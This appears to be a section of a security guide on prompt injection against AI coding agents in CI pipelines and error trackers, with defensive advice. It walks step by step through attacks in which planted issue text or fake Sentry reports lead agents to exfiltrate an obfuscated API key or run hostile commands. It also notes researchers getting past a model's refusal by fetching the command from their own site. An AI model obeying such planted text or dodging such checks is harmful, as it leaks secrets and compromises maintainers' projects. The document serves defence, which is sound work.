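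The Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude Code on a runner, where it can review pull requests, answer comments and change files. By default, only people with write access to the project can start it. A project can lift that restriction, for example to label strangers' issues automatically, but Anthropic marks the setting as risky.

Anthropic had prepared for planted text in such runs. When a project let outsiders start the action, Claude Code tried to remove secrets from the environment variables that it passed to shell commands, and it could run those commands in a sandbox. In June 2026 Microsoft reported that the file-reading tool had no such protection. The attack worked like this:

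1. An outsider posts an issue containing planted text. A comment or the description of a pull request would also do.
2. The workflow copies the text into the prompt. The model follows it and calls the file-reading tool.
3. The tool opens a special file in which Linux lists a running program's environment variables. Because the tool runs inside Claude Code's own process, the list still includes the project's Anthropic API key, the access token that pays for the model.
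4. The model sends out the key. Depending on the workflow, it can use a web request, a comment on the issue or the run's log.

Two more safeguards should have interfered with the last step. Microsoft expected Claude to refuse to reveal anything that looked like an API key, and GitHub redacts secrets in known formats from logs and comments. But the planted text presented the task as legitimate and had the model alter the key before revealing it. Neither the model nor GitHub's scanner recognized the altered key, and an attacker could easily have restored the original.

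Microsoft ran this attack in its own lab and published no success rate. Its researchers first had an AI model explore the runner for an hour without access to the code, and it found nothing useful. They found the flaw after they gave the model the code and directed its work. An attacker who already knew of the flaw would have needed less work, because a public project's workflow file shows which tools the agent has and therefore how a secret could get out.

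Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5 in version 2.1.128. The file-reading tool now refuses to open some files in /proc, the folder where Linux presents information about running programs. This fix is narrower than putting the tool in the same sandbox as the shell, and it protects the key only if it blocks every file through which the tool could reach the key.

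Other researchers found similar problems that year. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub patched their products in April after one researcher reported flaws in them. Anthropic rated the flaw in its Claude Code Security Review action 9.4 out of 10. Its system card had already described the action as "not hardened against prompt injection", because it was meant for text from trusted contributors. In August, the security company Novee showed that a single issue filed by an outsider could compromise workflows using agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*).

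Attackers are already trying this outside laboratories. Microsoft began its research after it saw planted instructions in public repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk* describes further flaws in Anthropic's action and reports that attackers had exploited some variants before public disclosure.

### Planted error reports

Outsiders can also plant text in tools that look internal. Sentry, for example, collects error reports from websites and apps. If a page in Ana's shop crashes, the customer's browser sends Sentry a report using a key in the page's code. The key is public by design and only allows submitting reports, but anyone can copy it and submit a fake report.

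Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 9, 2026) describes how the company's researchers made a false report look like Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's tool server and ran the command in it. In the tests, the command installed a harmless package, but a hostile one could have used the developer's permissions to collect cloud keys, GitHub tokens and other secrets.

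Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack also worked in automated cloud pipelines, although most accounts describe it on a developer's laptop. If a pipeline has an agent look at new errors every night, the attacker doesn't have to wait for a developer to ask about them.

Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on its planted errors. News reports also give a success rate of 85% but disagree about what it measures. The Hacker News (2026) and Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, give it for several popular agents, while Callahan (2026), in *Agentjacking*, gives it for Claude Code alone. None of the three gives the number of attempts or the models involved, so the figure mainly shows that the attack worked often. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations whose public keys would let someone submit a false report. An organization can use Sentry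 without connecting an agent to it, so this is not a count of vulnerable agents. Tenet sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from a large number.

Tenet's 85% success rate is far higher than the near-zero rates for Claude in the Trajectory Labs test a month later. Tenet's agents may have used older models, but the tests also defined success differently. Trajectory Labs counted an attack only if it caused irreversible harm, while Tenet counted one if the agent ran a package that looked like a diagnostic tool. Agents in the IssueTrojanBench tests also installed fake packages far more readily than they followed most other planted requests.

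Tenet told the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the command. Barak Sternberg of Tenet told TechSpective (2026) that an agent investigating an apparently real error treats the fix as its own conclusion, so it doesn't apply a warning about outside instructions. This explanation is plausible, but the test results alone can't confirm it.

Tenet informed Sentry on June 3. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string, which an attacker can avoid by writing a different one. Sentry has a point, because a service that accepts errors from every visitor's browser can't easily tell which ones are invented. Sternberg largely agrees. He told TechSpective that Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with a report, and that Anthropic doesn't know enough about each business to tell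 a legitimate new package from a malicious one. The company that connects the agent to Sentry is in the best position to limit what the agent can do with a report.

### Approval before and after the run

On a server, people can still decide who may start the agent and what happens to its work. Requiring write access keeps strangers from starting a run, but the agent can still read text they wrote. A project maintainer may ask Claude to deal with a stranger's issue without noticing instructions hidden in it. Microsoft found planted text in an HTML comment, which a browser doesn't display but the model receives.

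Anthropic's action removes HTML comments, invisible characters and several other kinds of hidden text. Anthropic warns in *Security* that attackers may find new ways to hide instructions, and advises maintainers to read the raw text first. Maintainers can also choose whose comments reach the model.

Bots can bypass the restriction on who can start a run. The action doesn't check whether permitted bots have write access. If a public project permits all bots, an outsider can create one and use it to start the agent with any prompt they choose.

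People approve changes after the run, before they are merged into the project. By default, when someone mentions Claude in a comment, Claude puts its changes on a separate branch and supplies a link, and a person has to open the pull request. Maintainers then review the changes as a diff.

This review can catch attacks like one that Microsoft observed. Someone had copied a large documentation project, apparently to practice on the copy. An issue disguised as a feature request led the agent to add an invisible image to a page and open a pull request. If a maintainer had merged the change, the page would have run a script that sent the attacker visitors' session tokens, which keep them logged in. The line that added the image would have been visible in the diff.

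Reviewing changes before merging can't protect a secret that has already left the runner. In Microsoft's attack on the Claude Code action, the run that leaked the key might have produced nothing for the maintainers to review, or a correct bug fix.

### Refusal with nobody to fall back on

During the run, the model has to recognize planted instructions without help from a person. Claude Code's automatic reviewer normally hands decisions back to the developer after repeatedly blocking actions, but on a server no developer is there to make them.

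While Microsoft's researchers were setting up their own test, Claude Sonnet refused to run a command that opened a connection for controlling the runner. They got around this by having the agent fetch the command from a site they owned. Microsoft still recommends a system message that names the untrusted sources and gives the agent one narrow job, but only as an extra layer that stops simple attacks. Tenet's results don't support a much stronger claim.

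### Rules for secrets and tools

Protection in a pipeline therefore has to come mainly from limits on what the agent can access and do. Microsoft applies the Rule of Two to workflows, so a workflow that reads outsiders' text may have access to secrets or be able to change or send anything, but not both.

The agent's GitHub token should be read-only. GitHub built its Agentic Workflows, a newer system for running agents in pipelines, around this rule. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, the agent has read permission, and a separate mechanism posts any comment or new issue it requests. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agents run in temporary sandboxes and that changes can be reviewed before they take effect. In Ana's case, the agent could propose a label without a token that can edit the project.

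An agent with a read-only token can still leak private data if the token covers too many repositories. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* describes an attack called GitLost, which Noma Security published in July 2026. A public issue steered an agent that could read the organization's private repositories and post public comments. Both actions were permitted, so the token should have covered only the issue's repository.

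Runs that outsiders can start should have no secrets. GitHub's ordinary `pull_request` event already withholds them from pull requests from forks, and GitHub's Agentic Workflows block forks unless the project permits them. If a workflow with secrets has to examine an outsider's code, Anthropic advises putting that code in a subfolder, so that the agent doesn't start with the outsider's files as its project folder.

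The agent's own model key is harder to remove, because the agent can't work without access to a model. A proxy outside the runner can hold the key, as the previous section describes for other credentials. Where that isn't possible, Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts for unusual use, so the owner can notice a theft and revoke one key without stopping the other workflows.

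For GitHub access, Anthropic advises using the token that GitHub creates for each job, which expires when the job ends, and never a personal token. A personal token stays the same from run to run, so an attacker who gets a few characters from each run could eventually assemble the whole token. Limiting the agent's tools slows this attack but may not prevent it.

The list of tools the agent may use should be short. Anthropic's example for runs that outsiders can start permits only one shell command, which displays an issue. A project can also limit how often the agent may call a particular script. If the agent can call the script that edits labels only twice per run, planted text could still make it mislabel an issue, but not relabel hundreds.

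Network limits would also help against planted error reports. Tenet released settings for Claude Code and Cursor that block connections to unlisted sites, and *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) describes this block as their main protection. The settings also require approval for commands, but that doesn't help on an unattended server. Tenet's test package came from the public npm registry, so a pipeline that allows npm for ordinary work could still download a similar package. The network rule would then have to stop the package from sending anything out.

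These limits must also cover whatever uses the agent's answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, describes attacks in which an outsider's text influences the model's answer and a later script uses that answer. Suppose Ana's agent has no secrets and only writes a summary of each issue, but a later job with her deployment token pastes the summary into a shell command. A stranger who controls the summary may then run a command with that token. The later job should accept only the answers it expects, such as one label from a fixed list, and never run the agent's text as code.
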